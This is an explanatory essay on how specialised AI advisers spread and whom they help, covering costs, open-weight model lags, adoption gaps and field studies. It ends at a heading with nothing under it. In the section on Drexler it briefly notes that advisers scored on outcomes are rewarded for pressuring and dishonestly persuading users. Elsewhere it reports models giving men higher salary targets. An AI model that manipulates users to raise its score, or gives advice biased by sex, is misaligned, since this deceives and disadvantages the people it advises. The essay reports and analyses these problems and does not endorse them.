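# Who gains when specialised AI advisers spread among individuals, firms and states

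## What is a specialised AI adviser, and what kind of advantage can it give?

An AI adviser is an artificial intelligence system that recommends what to do and leaves the decision to its user. For example, a used-car buyer might describe a car to a chatbot, learn that the asking price is high for the mileage, and then decide whether to haggle. An AI delegate, by contrast, decides and acts for its user. Given a budget and a description of the car, it would write to the seller, bargain and close the deal. A specialised adviser is one built, adapted or sold for one kind of task. A tenant might use one that reads leases and points out clauses worth contesting. Similar products serve doctors, lawyers, investors, negotiators and people who look for flaws in software.

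Expert advice used to come only from human experts, who are scarce and expensive. Software that gives comparable advice cheaply could narrow the gap between those who could always afford an expert and those who could not. It could also widen the gap if those who could already afford experts get better software or do more with its advice.

### Many services in place of one agent

The idea of a world full of bounded AI advisers owes a good deal to the engineer Eric Drexler. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task with bounded time and resources. He was arguing against the usual picture of advanced AI, in which a single general agent improves itself and pursues goals across the whole world. A translation system, the model case, may need wide knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but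 its task is still to turn one text into another, which requires no plans beyond that. The collection as a whole has general ability because one of its services is developing new ones.

For design, planning and strategy, Drexler expected people to collect competing proposals from independent AI systems, have other systems criticise the proposals, and then choose. The advisers would set out each option's projected costs, benefits and risks. He expected people to keep the choice even if machines became better at choosing, because a system able to make an excellent decision can also suggest a set of excellent options. Most strategic decisions leave time for a person to choose among options, though missile guidance and high-speed trading do not.

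These advantages depend on how developers score the adviser's advice. If they score it by the results it brings about, they reward persuasion, including dishonest persuasion, because advice that the user ignores has no results. Drexler proposes scoring advice by the results that would follow if the user took it. The probability that the user takes it then doesn't affect the score, so pressuring the user doesn't raise it. Drexler did not expect the market to adopt this remedy unprompted, since developers who compete for users may do better with appealing advice than with useful advice. An adviser's loyalty is the degree to which it serves its user's interests rather than those of its maker, a seller or another party.

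*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a critique that followed conversations with Drexler, doubted that humans would keep making the final choice. It argued that once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, there is no reason to keep the chief executive, and competition for efficiency will remove the post. The AI would then be a delegate rather than an adviser, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler accepted that this would be dangerous but thought the incentive weak, because leaders who cede high-level decisions take on growing risks for shrinking benefits. The disagreement is about what the human adds. If people have preferences that nobody can fully write down, their choice among options carries information that the adviser lacks, though much less when the goal is as easy to state as a share price.

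The second point in the same critique has held up well. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. If many AI services also need similar faculties, merging them into one system would be more efficient than building each separately.

### Why most specialised advisers are general models underneath

In 2019 Drexler wrote that in AI "Generality is a challenge, not a default". Large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, have since made generality the default. One model can now translate, discuss a rash and comment on a lease. To build a specialised adviser, developers usually take a general model and add tools (a search engine for medical journals), data (a firm's past bids) or limits (a rule against answering questions outside the field). *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares doctors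 with Doctorina, a clinical system for patients that is built this way around underlying language models.

Medicine has the most direct tests of how much the additions help, and their results disagree. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 practising American physicians to compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. The 620 questions were ones doctors had actually put to OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical adviser. Its competitors were three frontier models (models among the most capable at the time): GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 percentage points. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's share of losses exceeded its share of wins by 21 points.

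OpenEvidence won clearly, but it had supplied the questions and run the survey itself. An independent statistician analysed the results, though only 149 of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed completed the evaluation. The general models received the questions with little of the prompting that a careful developer would add. The lead in accuracy shrank to 14 points on questions from a separate benchmark. Feng and colleagues also discuss a rival study in which general tools beat specialised ones, including OpenEvidence, on several clinical measures. That study took its questions from an organisation's ChatGPT system and used 12 graders from one institution. In each case, the winner was the kind of tool whose own users had asked the questions. Doctors may well bring different questions to different tools, and a product tuned to its users' questions should do well on them.

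Training a model further on medical material is a different kind of specialisation, with a weaker record. In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), a test on images of wounds, the general chatbots ChatGPT and Claude scored 72.5% and 62.1% and beat the specialised medical models. MedGemma is a medical version of Gemma 3, an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Neither version of MedGemma did better than plain Gemma 3, a comparison that comes close to isolating the effect of the medical training. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialised models often won on the types of image that matched their training. But general models frequently caught up with or passed them after light adaptation, provided that whoever adapted them had labelled examples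 and the means to check the result.

If a specialised adviser is mostly a general model, access to the best specialised advice depends heavily on access to the best general models, and a new general model can improve advice in many fields at once.

### Uneven development

Competing proposals and mutual criticism work best when the competitors are roughly equal, and an early objection to the services model was that they may not be. Suppose one country discovers a much cheaper way to run neural networks and keeps it secret. Its AI services would pull ahead of everyone else's, and its rivals could not catch up even if the software leaked, because they would lack the hardware to run it. The country would then have no equals to threaten retaliation, which was supposed to discourage anyone from using AI to dominate the rest.

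Drexler had already conceded much of this. If AI speeds up AI research and the fastest tools are proprietary, wide gaps could open between competing groups, and a single leader could end up with the strongest capabilities. He argues only that the services model does not make this inevitable, since automated research is compatible with many developers as well as with one. That seems right, but it means that the model cannot be used to predict who will have which capabilities.

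*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) offers three dimensions for describing the gaps. The paper is about delegates, meaning AI agents that pursue goals with considerable autonomy, but the dimensions fit advisers too.

Availability is whether someone can use an AI system at all. Sharp and colleagues distinguish two ways a system can be unavailable. First, it may be out of reach because nobody sells it in the user's country, the law forbids it or the infrastructure to run it is missing. Vetted access, under which a developer releases a model only to users whom it or a government has approved, is a barrier of this first kind. Second, the system may be on offer, but the user cannot afford it, does not read its language or does not know how to use it. A working agent also requires more than a model, since it needs surrounding software and some expertise to set up.

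The quality of an AI adviser has several parts that can vary independently: reasoning and knowledge, speed, reliability, the ability to use outside tools and databases, and what Sharp and colleagues call disposition. An aggressive disposition may help in a negotiation but do harm in customer service. Good reasoning could become cheap for everyone while the owners of important databases still decide whose systems may connect to them.

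Quantity is how many copies someone can run. Many copies can explore many approaches to a problem at the same time, and several mediocre systems sometimes outperform one good one, particularly if they differ from each other. When the copies are nearly identical, their work overlaps and each additional copy soon adds much less.

Sharp and colleagues argue that delegates differ from earlier tools in two ways that can create new imbalances of power, though they do not predict whether delegates will widen existing divides or, if capable ones are within everyone's reach, narrow them. The first difference is that delegates can be used at a larger scale. The value of extra advisers is limited by the user's attention, because somebody has to read every recommendation, whereas extra delegates can each do a separate job. Running many of them is closer to directing a workforce than to owning a better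 instrument, and the advantage can keep growing with the budget. The second difference is that delegates interact with each other. They may bargain, bid and plan against one another at machine speed, in which case a difference in quality between two systems directly affects the outcome, without human judgment to moderate it.

Both points are plausible, but neither has been measured much yet. *Agentic Inequality* is a conceptual paper that ends with a research agenda for governance, and it calls for measurements that include controlled contests between stronger and weaker agents. Experiments on bargaining have begun to compare advisers with delegates. *Agentic Inequality* also notes a limit to the advantage of scale, which is that each extra delegate adds less when the delegates are nearly identical.

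### Productive and positional advantage

An advantage does not necessarily make anyone better off overall. Drexler's report draws a useful distinction between "superpowers" and "supercapabilities". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "superpowers" for abilities that a very advanced AI might have in fields such as hacking or strategic planning. He defined a superpower as exceeding the combined abilities of everyone else, so only one party at a time can hold a given one. Supercapabilities are enormous by present standards, but any number of parties can have them at once. A cure for a disease is just as useful when others have it too, while a secret method for winning wars is less useful once rivals have it.

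Even ordinary advice can give a productive or a positional advantage. A productive advantage is a gain that remains when everyone has it, while a positional advantage exists only because others have less.

Take two firms that compete for a contract worth 100. They are equally good, so without advice each has an even chance and expects 50. An AI adviser that helps to write bids costs 10. If only one firm buys it, that firm's chance of winning rises to 70% and the other's falls to 30%. If both buy it, the chances are even again. After the cost of the advice, a firm can expect:

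| | Rival has no adviser | Rival has an adviser |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firm does not buy | 50 | 30 |
| Firm buys | 60 | 40 |

Whatever its rival does, each firm is better off by 10 if it buys. So both buy, and each ends up with 40 instead of the 50 it would have had if neither had bought, even though the advice works as advertised. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The seller of the adviser receives the 20 that the two firms lose between them. The seller could charge more, because each firm still does better to buy at any price below 20. At a price just below 20, each firm would be left with little more than 30.

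Now suppose the advice also improves the work, so that the contract is worth 140 when both firms use it. Each firm has an even chance of winning, so it expects 70 and keeps 60 after paying for the adviser. Both are better off than they were without advice. They would break even if the contract were worth 120, and below that they would spend more on advisers than they gained from the better work. Most real advice probably both improves the work and helps a firm take business from its rival, and a firm that sees only its own results cannot easily tell how much of its gain came at its rival's expense.

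The firms in the example are identical, but real competitors seldom are. One may know the customer's true budget because it has worked for the customer before. This is an information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows something relevant that another does not. An adviser can reduce the asymmetry by telling the newcomer what to ask, or increase it if only the better-informed firm has an adviser. Firms also differ in their complementary assets, the things a user needs besides the advice to profit from it, such as judgment, data, money or staff. For example, a recommended price is of little use to a firm where nobody can tell whether that price covers costs.

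The example also treats the two bids as independent. They may not be if both firms consult a common adviser, meaning one system that several competitors in a market use. The customer who pays for the contract could then gain or lose as well.

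## How widely are capable advisers available, and what gaps remain?

In 2026 most specialised advisers were built on general models, which were quickly becoming cheaper at any given level of ability. The best models that anyone could download were only months behind the best on sale. But fewer than one in five working-age people used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), and some of the most capable models were available only to approved users or to their developers' own staff.

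### The price of a given level

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that covered mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. On average the cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model from the same developer matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

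The price of using a model that achieves a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches that score, by about two-thirds each quarter. Two years later, it falls by about one-third each quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can charge a premium for a new level of ability until competitors match it.

The 13-fold figure is an average over a few tests, and other estimates differ. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and earlier estimates it cites run from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the score. Part of the fall may be temporary. As one reader commented under Roodman and Bye's article, investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so today's prices may not cover costs. But even a 3-fold fall each year would cut the price of a $100 task to about $4 in three years.

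A single piece of advice already costs an individual little. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese technology site, includes developers' list prices from late November, which are set per token (a fragment of a word). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra each cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.15 and $0.60. If a tenant's lease and questions come to 30,000 tokens and the model writes 5,000, including its reasoning, the advice costs 44 cents from Claude and less than one cent from DeepSeek. Neither price would deter many tenants, but a company that checks a million contracts of this length a year would pay $440,000 for Claude or $7,500 for DeepSeek.

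AI bills have not fallen along with prices. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models, the average token price fell 83% between early January and mid-November 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*, but paid volume grew 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold. Some of that growth came from new customers. *The Price of Progress* gives a more general reason to expect bills to rise. The cost of running frontier models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the cost of a fixed level of performance fell. New models tend to be larger and to reason at greater length, which uses more tokens. Users who always want the best model may therefore pay more each year, even though last year's quality soon costs almost nothing.

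### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Open-weight models limit how long a developer can charge a premium. Once the parameters are public, any company with the hardware can sell access to the model, and the original developer cannot withdraw it.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by counting the days since a public closed model first reached the same benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released in early November, and the other 29 days are the time that had passed since then.

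The delay shows little sign of disappearing. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024. The later DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, gives an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. It compares the 2026 gap in ability to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

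The lag also depends on the task. In cybersecurity it was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had estimated four to seven months in July, down from a range of six to ten. In its tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on narrow tasks, but only one released seven months earlier on longer exercises. An overall score may therefore overstate how well open-weight models can advise on long, complicated work. Task length does not fully explain the longer lags, however, because Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months in interpreting photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

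Most people who download the largest open-weight models could not run them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models. One such model, Kimi K3, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. On a general index, the best open-weight model of any size scored three points below the leading closed model, the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below.

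The usual solution is to rent the model from a hosting company, which is cheap but requires a connection and sends the company the user's data. A doctor or lawyer who has to keep records on site needs a model small enough to run there. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. That lag is a substantial disadvantage against a rival with a frontier model, but a model as good as last year's best can still give capable advice.

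### Who uses AI

AI use remains unequal even though models are cheap. The table shows Microsoft's estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during the second quarter of 2026. The figures for Britain and the United States come from ITPro's *Microsoft says AI is causing a workforce rupture among British businesses*, and the other figures come from Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*.

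| Country or region | Share using generative AI |
|---|---:|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 64.3% |
| France | 49.6% |
| United Kingdom | 43.7% |
| United States | 33.0% |
| Colombia | 25.9% |
| Brazil | 20.2% |
| Global North | 28.8% |
| Global South | 16.2% |
| World | 18.8% |

The United States develops many of the strongest models but ranks only 21st in use, which supports Microsoft's conclusion that frontier capability does not automatically lead to wide use. Microsoft also concludes that most productivity gains will probably come from routine applications, but it sells such applications, and the ranking is not evidence for this second claim.

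Microsoft also warns that the gap between North and South is widening, which is true in percentage points. THD's *L'IA se répand très vite, mais aggrave le clivage* puts the gap at 9.8 points in early 2025 and 12.1 in the first quarter of 2026, and by the second quarter it was 12.6. In relative terms, the gap has barely changed this year. Use in the North was about 1.8 times use in the South in both quarters. From the first quarter to the second, use grew by 5.2% in the South and 4.7% in the North, so the South is barely catching up.

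Limited internet access, digital skills and electricity are probably larger obstacles than the price of tokens. THD cites Microsoft's report that 65.7% of people in the South have internet access, against 90.1% in the North, and 48.2% have basic digital skills, against 70.1%. Electricity is also less widely available in the South. Language has become less of a barrier. On a knowledge test in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, models' average shortfall compared with English shrank from about 10 points in 2024 to less than one. Speakers of languages outside the test may still get worse advice.

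Microsoft estimates these figures from usage data, adjusted for internet access and the mix of devices in each country. The data leave out some newer AI services, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, and Microsoft expects its figure for China in particular to rise when it adds them. National averages also hide differences between rich and poor households and between large and small firms.

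### Having an account and getting useful advice

Microsoft's measure counts someone who tried a chatbot once in the quarter the same as someone who consults one all day. It also includes use for any purpose, and much AI use has little to do with expert advice. Microsoft's analysis of conversations with its Copilot assistant found that requests for advice were relatively more common in the North, while schoolwork and learning new skills stood out in the South. If the same holds for other products, the gap between North and South is wider for using AI as an adviser than for using AI at all.

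Acting on the advice adds further costs. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that the price of a benchmark score leaves out the retries, the checking and the person who signs off the result. These can easily cost more than the advice. Suppose an employee on $40 an hour spends 15 minutes checking the 44-cent lease review. The total is $10.44. If the price of the AI falls to 4 cents, the total falls to $10.04, a saving of about 4%. A tenant who cannot check the review has to trust it blindly, pay someone who can check it, or ignore it. Cheaper tokens help with that problem only if the extra computation makes the advice reliable enough to need less checking.

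### Layers of access in late 2026

Two people who "use AI" may be using different systems. Free chatbots usually limit how much a person can ask and how long the strongest models will work on a question. Paying by subscription or by the token buys more of both. At list prices, $1 buys 25,000 output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and 100,000 from GPT-6.2 Sol.

An enterprise system may run on the same model as a paid account, but the firm adds its own data so that the adviser can consult past bids, contracts and customer records. This costs more than the price per token suggests, because somebody has to organise the records, decide which employees may see them and maintain the system. Large firms can spread those costs over more users and are more likely to have useful records.

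The next layer is models restricted to vetted users, which money alone does not buy. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Only five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model from China's Zhipu AI had similarly strong abilities. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Barry's independent estimate of the lag in cybersecurity is only slightly longer than five months.

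Finally, developers have unreleased models that only their own staff and perhaps a few partners can use. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached a given score privately before any public model did. His 93 days are therefore a minimum, because the public's lag behind the best existing model also includes the time its developer keeps it in-house.

### When is an older model good enough?

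If prices keep falling at Roodman and Bye's average rate, an analysis that costs $100 with today's best model will cost less than $8 in a year and about 60 cents in two. By then an open-weight model will probably be able to do the same analysis, perhaps on a home computer. But the best model will also have improved. A firm that always stays three months ahead of its rivals has a permanent advantage, even though they eventually get everything it had.

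This lead is worth little for many tasks, such as explaining a lease or school algebra. These tasks don't get harder as models improve, so once an adviser handles them reliably, a better one has little to add. The ranking that IT之家 reports offers some indirect evidence. It comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. On general questions, the gap between the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and Kimi K3.1 Pro implies that voters would prefer Gemini about 56% of the time. On building web pages, the leader would beat Kimi about 69% of the time. The answer voters prefer may not be the correct one, but they evidently notice the extra quality much more easily in some kinds of work than in others.

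Relative quality matters most when the other side is also getting advice, as in a lawsuit, an auction or the contest for a contract in the earlier example. The difference between the advisers at the time is what matters, so a cheaper model a year later doesn't help someone who has already lost the contract.

Some security tasks need only a good enough model, while others reward a lead in capability. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. An attacker working from published fixes needs only a model that can finish while users are still vulnerable. A defender has to find and fix the flaw before attackers exploit it, so even a few months' lead in capability is valuable.

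Access to the best model can also matter when the user has no rival. A patient with a rare disease that only the newest model can identify gains a great deal from access to it now. In a year the same diagnosis may cost almost nothing, which helps later patients.

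## Does the same advice help strong or weak users more?

Two people can gain very different amounts from the same AI adviser. When a software company gave one to its support staff, the weakest workers improved most, which narrowed the gap between them and their stronger colleagues. Researchers who gave one to small businesses in Kenya found that the gap between stronger and weaker businesses widened, and the weaker ones did worse than similar businesses without it.

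### Where the weakest gained most

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software. A specialised adviser followed each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. Its developer took a version of GPT-3 and trained it further on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best workers. Most of the rollout took place in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT existed.

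Only two people trained the company's staff to use the adviser, so members of the same team got access at different times. Although the company did not choose at random who got it, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare how a worker's results changed after getting access with how results changed among co-workers who were still waiting.

On average, workers with the adviser resolved 15% more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth, ranked by their earlier speed, success and customer ratings, resolved 36% more. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in problems resolved per hour, and their success rate and customer ratings fell slightly. New workers also learned the job faster with the adviser. After two months, they did as well as colleagues with more than six months' experience but no adviser.

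The likely explanation is that the adviser passed on the habits of the best workers, who therefore had little to learn from it. Weaker workers' messages came to resemble those of stronger ones. When technical faults cut off the adviser, people who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely. Such faults were rare, so this last estimate is rough.

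The best workers' small losses may come from distraction, or from sending an adequate suggested reply instead of writing a better one. These workers followed more of the suggestions over time, even though the quality of their chats had fallen. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, also found that the AI disrupted top performers' work. Chats there became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but just as many customers came back within three days, so faster service did not mean that more problems stayed solved.

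### Where the gap widened

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2026), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs with businesses such as poultry farms, clothes shops and internet cafés. They gave 322 of them, chosen at random, an AI business adviser. The other 318 got guides written for small firms in developing countries. People rarely read such guides, so the comparison is close to one with no help at all. The owners reported their own revenues and profits, and giving both groups something reduced the risk that those with the AI adviser would report rosier figures to please the researchers.

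The adviser was GPT-4 with added instructions about small businesses in Kenya, and owners used it through WhatsApp. If an owner asked how to raise money, for example, the instructions steered it towards family, friends or a *chama* (an informal savings group) and away from venture capital. Each answer contained three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to learn more about one.

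Otis and colleagues found no detectable effect on average. They had planned in advance to look separately at owners above and below the median of earlier performance. Compared with similar owners without the adviser, those in the lower half who had it did nearly 10% worse, and those in the upper half did over 15% better. (A 2024 working paper had put the loss at about 8%.) The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain. If the adviser had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the loss less than 1% of the time, but one as large as the gain about 7% of the time.

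The "weak" owners were reasonably prepared to use a chatbot. The median participant was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year, and about a third of all participants used ChatGPT every week. The adviser's effect did not differ detectably between these weekly users and the rest, so familiarity with AI probably does not explain the split between strong and weak owners.

### Tracing the split to choices

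In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought that weaker owners did worse because they had asked about harder problems. They dropped this explanation after analysing the messages further. Weaker and stronger owners asked similar numbers and kinds of questions, received similar suggestions and were about equally likely to change something in response. The adviser received only what owners typed, so any difference in how it treated the two groups would have to come from their messages.

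The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, and the groups differed in which ones they carried out. Weaker owners tended to pick generic ones, especially cutting prices and spending on advertising, while stronger owners found changes that suited their business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), an article for managers by the same researchers, describes an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

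Advice to cut prices can ruin a business with thin margins but be harmless for a healthier one. If a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, a 10% price cut reduces its profit on each item from 20 shillings to 10, so it has to sell twice as many to make the same profit. A shop that buys the item for 60 shillings and makes the same cut has to sell only a third more.

Otis and colleagues attribute the split to judgment, the ability to tell good suggestions from bad. Money could also contribute, since gaming accessories cost something up front and a price cut does not. The experiment assigned access to the adviser at random, but the owners chose which suggestions to follow, so it cannot separate poor judgment from a lack of better options. Judgment and money are both complementary assets that free advice does not supply.

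### When the question shapes the answer

Both groups in Kenya got similar advice, but in personal finance the advice itself may differ because people describe their situations and wishes differently. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to write to an AI adviser about their finances, including how much to spend and how to invest. They used 952 people's questions to simulate what would happen to someone who followed advice from GPT-5.2, a general model, for a lifetime.

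The simulation followed 1,000 imaginary people from the age of 22. For each of them, every year, it took a question written by a real person of similar age, income and employment, inserted the imaginary person's figures and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model converted the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest. Random events such as job losses and market returns then determined the person's situation a year later.

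Following the advice would change most people's finances considerably. A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, nearly everyone came to own stocks and had more than $10,000 by the age of 30.

To compare groups, Choukhmane and colleagues reran the simulation with one group's questions at a time, using the same random events in each run. The table gives average wealth at 60. "Lower financial literacy" means at least one wrong answer on a five-question test.

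| Whose questions | Compared with | Wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---:|---|
| People with lower financial literacy | People with higher literacy | $46,000 (4.1%) less | Less in stocks |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice | People who had | $100,000 (5.7%) less | Less saving |
| Women | Men | $60,000 (4.1%) less | Less in stocks |

The percentages are not proportional to the dollar amounts because they come from a separate calculation that uses logarithms, which reduces the weight of very large fortunes.

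The simulation shows that one model gives different advice to people who write differently about the same financial circumstances. It does not prove that the advice leading to greater wealth at 60 was better. Stocks are risky, and someone who asks a cautious question may want a cautious answer. GPT-5.2 also generally advised people to save more than standard economic theory recommends, so those it advised to save less did not necessarily get worse advice.

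The gap between men and women may also arise partly because the model reacts to the user's sex. To separate this effect from that of the question's wording, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of questions that did not reveal the writer's sex and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They then measured the share of savings that GPT-5.2 recommended putting into diversified stock funds. Women's questions led to recommendations 0.96 percentage points lower than men's when the label was the same, and the female label lowered the recommendation by 0.54 points when the question was the same. Wording thus accounted for about two-thirds of the difference and the stated sex for one-third. These are effects on a single year's advice, so the $60,000 gap may not divide the same way. Labels for race had almost no effect.

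### Different advice for equal candidates

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, wrote the questions themselves to isolate how models respond to identity. They collected 86,000 answers from general models advising imaginary candidates on job negotiations. The candidates had the same qualifications and were applying for the same kinds of job, so any systematic difference between the advice given to men and women came from the model.

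In the first 6,000 answers, the candidates stated their sex, and the recommended salary targets averaged $2,408 higher for men. In the other 80,000, only first names and pronouns indicated the candidates' sex. All four models tested still recommended higher targets for men, but the gap was $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Born and colleagues warn against relying on an average across models that differ this much.

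The models also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate for. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation help higher for men. The prompts contained nothing about family or preferences. When 500 American adults rated the same items, those the models favoured for women were mostly ones people associate with caregivers.

Unlike the owners in Kenya, these candidates could not have avoided the difference by choosing better suggestions. A woman sees only her own answer, and a target of $140,000 looks reasonable if she does not know that a man would have been told to ask for $150,000. The study measured advice rather than pay, so it does not show how much of the gap would remain after an actual negotiation.

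### Why the results differ

Whether an adviser narrows or widens the gap seems to depend more on the task than on the strength of the model. The support staff, whose gap narrowed, had GPT-3, and the Kenyan entrepreneurs, whose gap widened, had the much more capable GPT-4, so a weaker model does not explain the widening.

*Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials, reviews this research and finds that AI narrowed gaps when it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked or when its output was reliably good. It widened them or did harm when users had to decide what to accept. The review cites an experiment with management consultants that fits this pattern well. AI narrowed the differences between consultants on tasks the model could handle, but on a task beyond its ability, consultants who used AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those who did not. Both results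 come from the same profession using the same technology, so the task most plausibly explains the difference.

However, the support staff also decided for themselves what to accept, and on average they followed only 38% of the suggestions. Their situation differed because much of the selection had happened before they saw any suggestions. The developer had trained the system on the best workers' chats, and it offered no suggestion on topics where it had too little data. A bad suggestion that got through was also relatively easy to spot, since the customer would soon object or ask again. A shopkeeper who cuts prices may wait months for a result, and even then cannot easily tell whether the cut or a bad season lowered profits.

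The tasks also differ in how much the user has to add. A support worker can send a suggested reply almost unchanged, but a business owner who decides to sell cold drinks has to find money for stock, choose what to buy and know whether customers will pay for it.

### Do better models remove the need for judgment?

An adviser that offers fewer bad ideas should make the user's judgment less important. Suppose that good suggestions raise a shop's profit by 4%, bad ones lower it by 6%, and each owner follows one suggestion. If half are bad, an owner who picks at random loses 1% on average, while an owner who always spots the bad ones gains 4%. If only one in ten is bad, the first owner gains 3% on average and the second still gains 4%, so the gap shrinks from five percentage points to one. The Kenyan experiment took place in 2023, and a current model might well do less harm.

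This reasoning assumes that the adviser understands what the user needs, and newer models may help less with that. Choukhmane and colleagues repeated part of their simulation with GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model, and its advice had much the same faults as GPT-5.2's. For example, both models recommended sharp spending cuts to people who had lost their jobs, even when they had ample savings. The researchers also estimated how patient a person would have to be for the advice to make sense, measured by the weight the person puts on next year's spending when this year's counts as 1. The estimate was 1.034 for GPT-5.2 and 1.032 for GPT-5.6 Terra. A value above 1 means caring more about spending next year than now, which is hard to justify as a general rule.

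Changing the question made more difference than changing the model. When the researchers replaced people's own questions with a detailed prompt about life-cycle planning, GPT-5.2's estimate fell to 0.99, and its advice reduced the impact of losing a job. Adding the missing financial figures to people's own questions had little effect on the advice after a job loss, so the way the prompt framed the task seems to have mattered more. This is encouraging for specialised advisers, because a developer can write such a prompt once and use it with every user's question. Even with the detailed prompt, however, GPT-5.2 rarely told people to rebalance their investments.

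Users do not always do better by exercising more of their own judgment. Choukhmane and colleagues cite a 2026 study of an AI investment adviser in which users who intervened more got worse returns for the risk they took. Those users may have differed in other ways, so intervening may not have caused the worse returns. But as advisers improve, overruling them should more often be a mistake, particularly for users who know little about the subject.

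Inequality need not fall steadily as AI improves. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) discusses a model by Benzell and Myers in which the outcome depends on whether workers who are good at one task tend to be good at others. Suppose, for example, that one shopkeeper scores 10 at bookkeeping and 4 at understanding customers, and another scores 4 and 8. Their totals are 14 and 12. An adviser that brings everyone up to 10 at bookkeeping changes the totals to 14 and 18, so the second shopkeeper moves ahead and the gap doubles. If a later adviser brings everyone up to 10 at both tasks, the gap disappears. If one shopkeeper had been better at both tasks from the start, the gap would have shrunk at each step.

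In the same paper's own randomised experiment, people who relied heavily on AI tended to do well on the task even if they engaged little with it themselves, but those who combined AI with sustained effort did substantially better on follow-up work. This difference may not matter to someone who needs one good answer, but it may matter more to a business owner who faces new decisions every week.

Human help could supply some of the missing judgment. David Holtz, one of the researchers in the Kenyan experiment, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence for combining AI advice with human coaches. He estimates that the AI adviser, once developed, costs only a few dollars per participant, so the coach's time would probably be the main expense in such a programme.

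## What happens when one side has a better adviser than the other?

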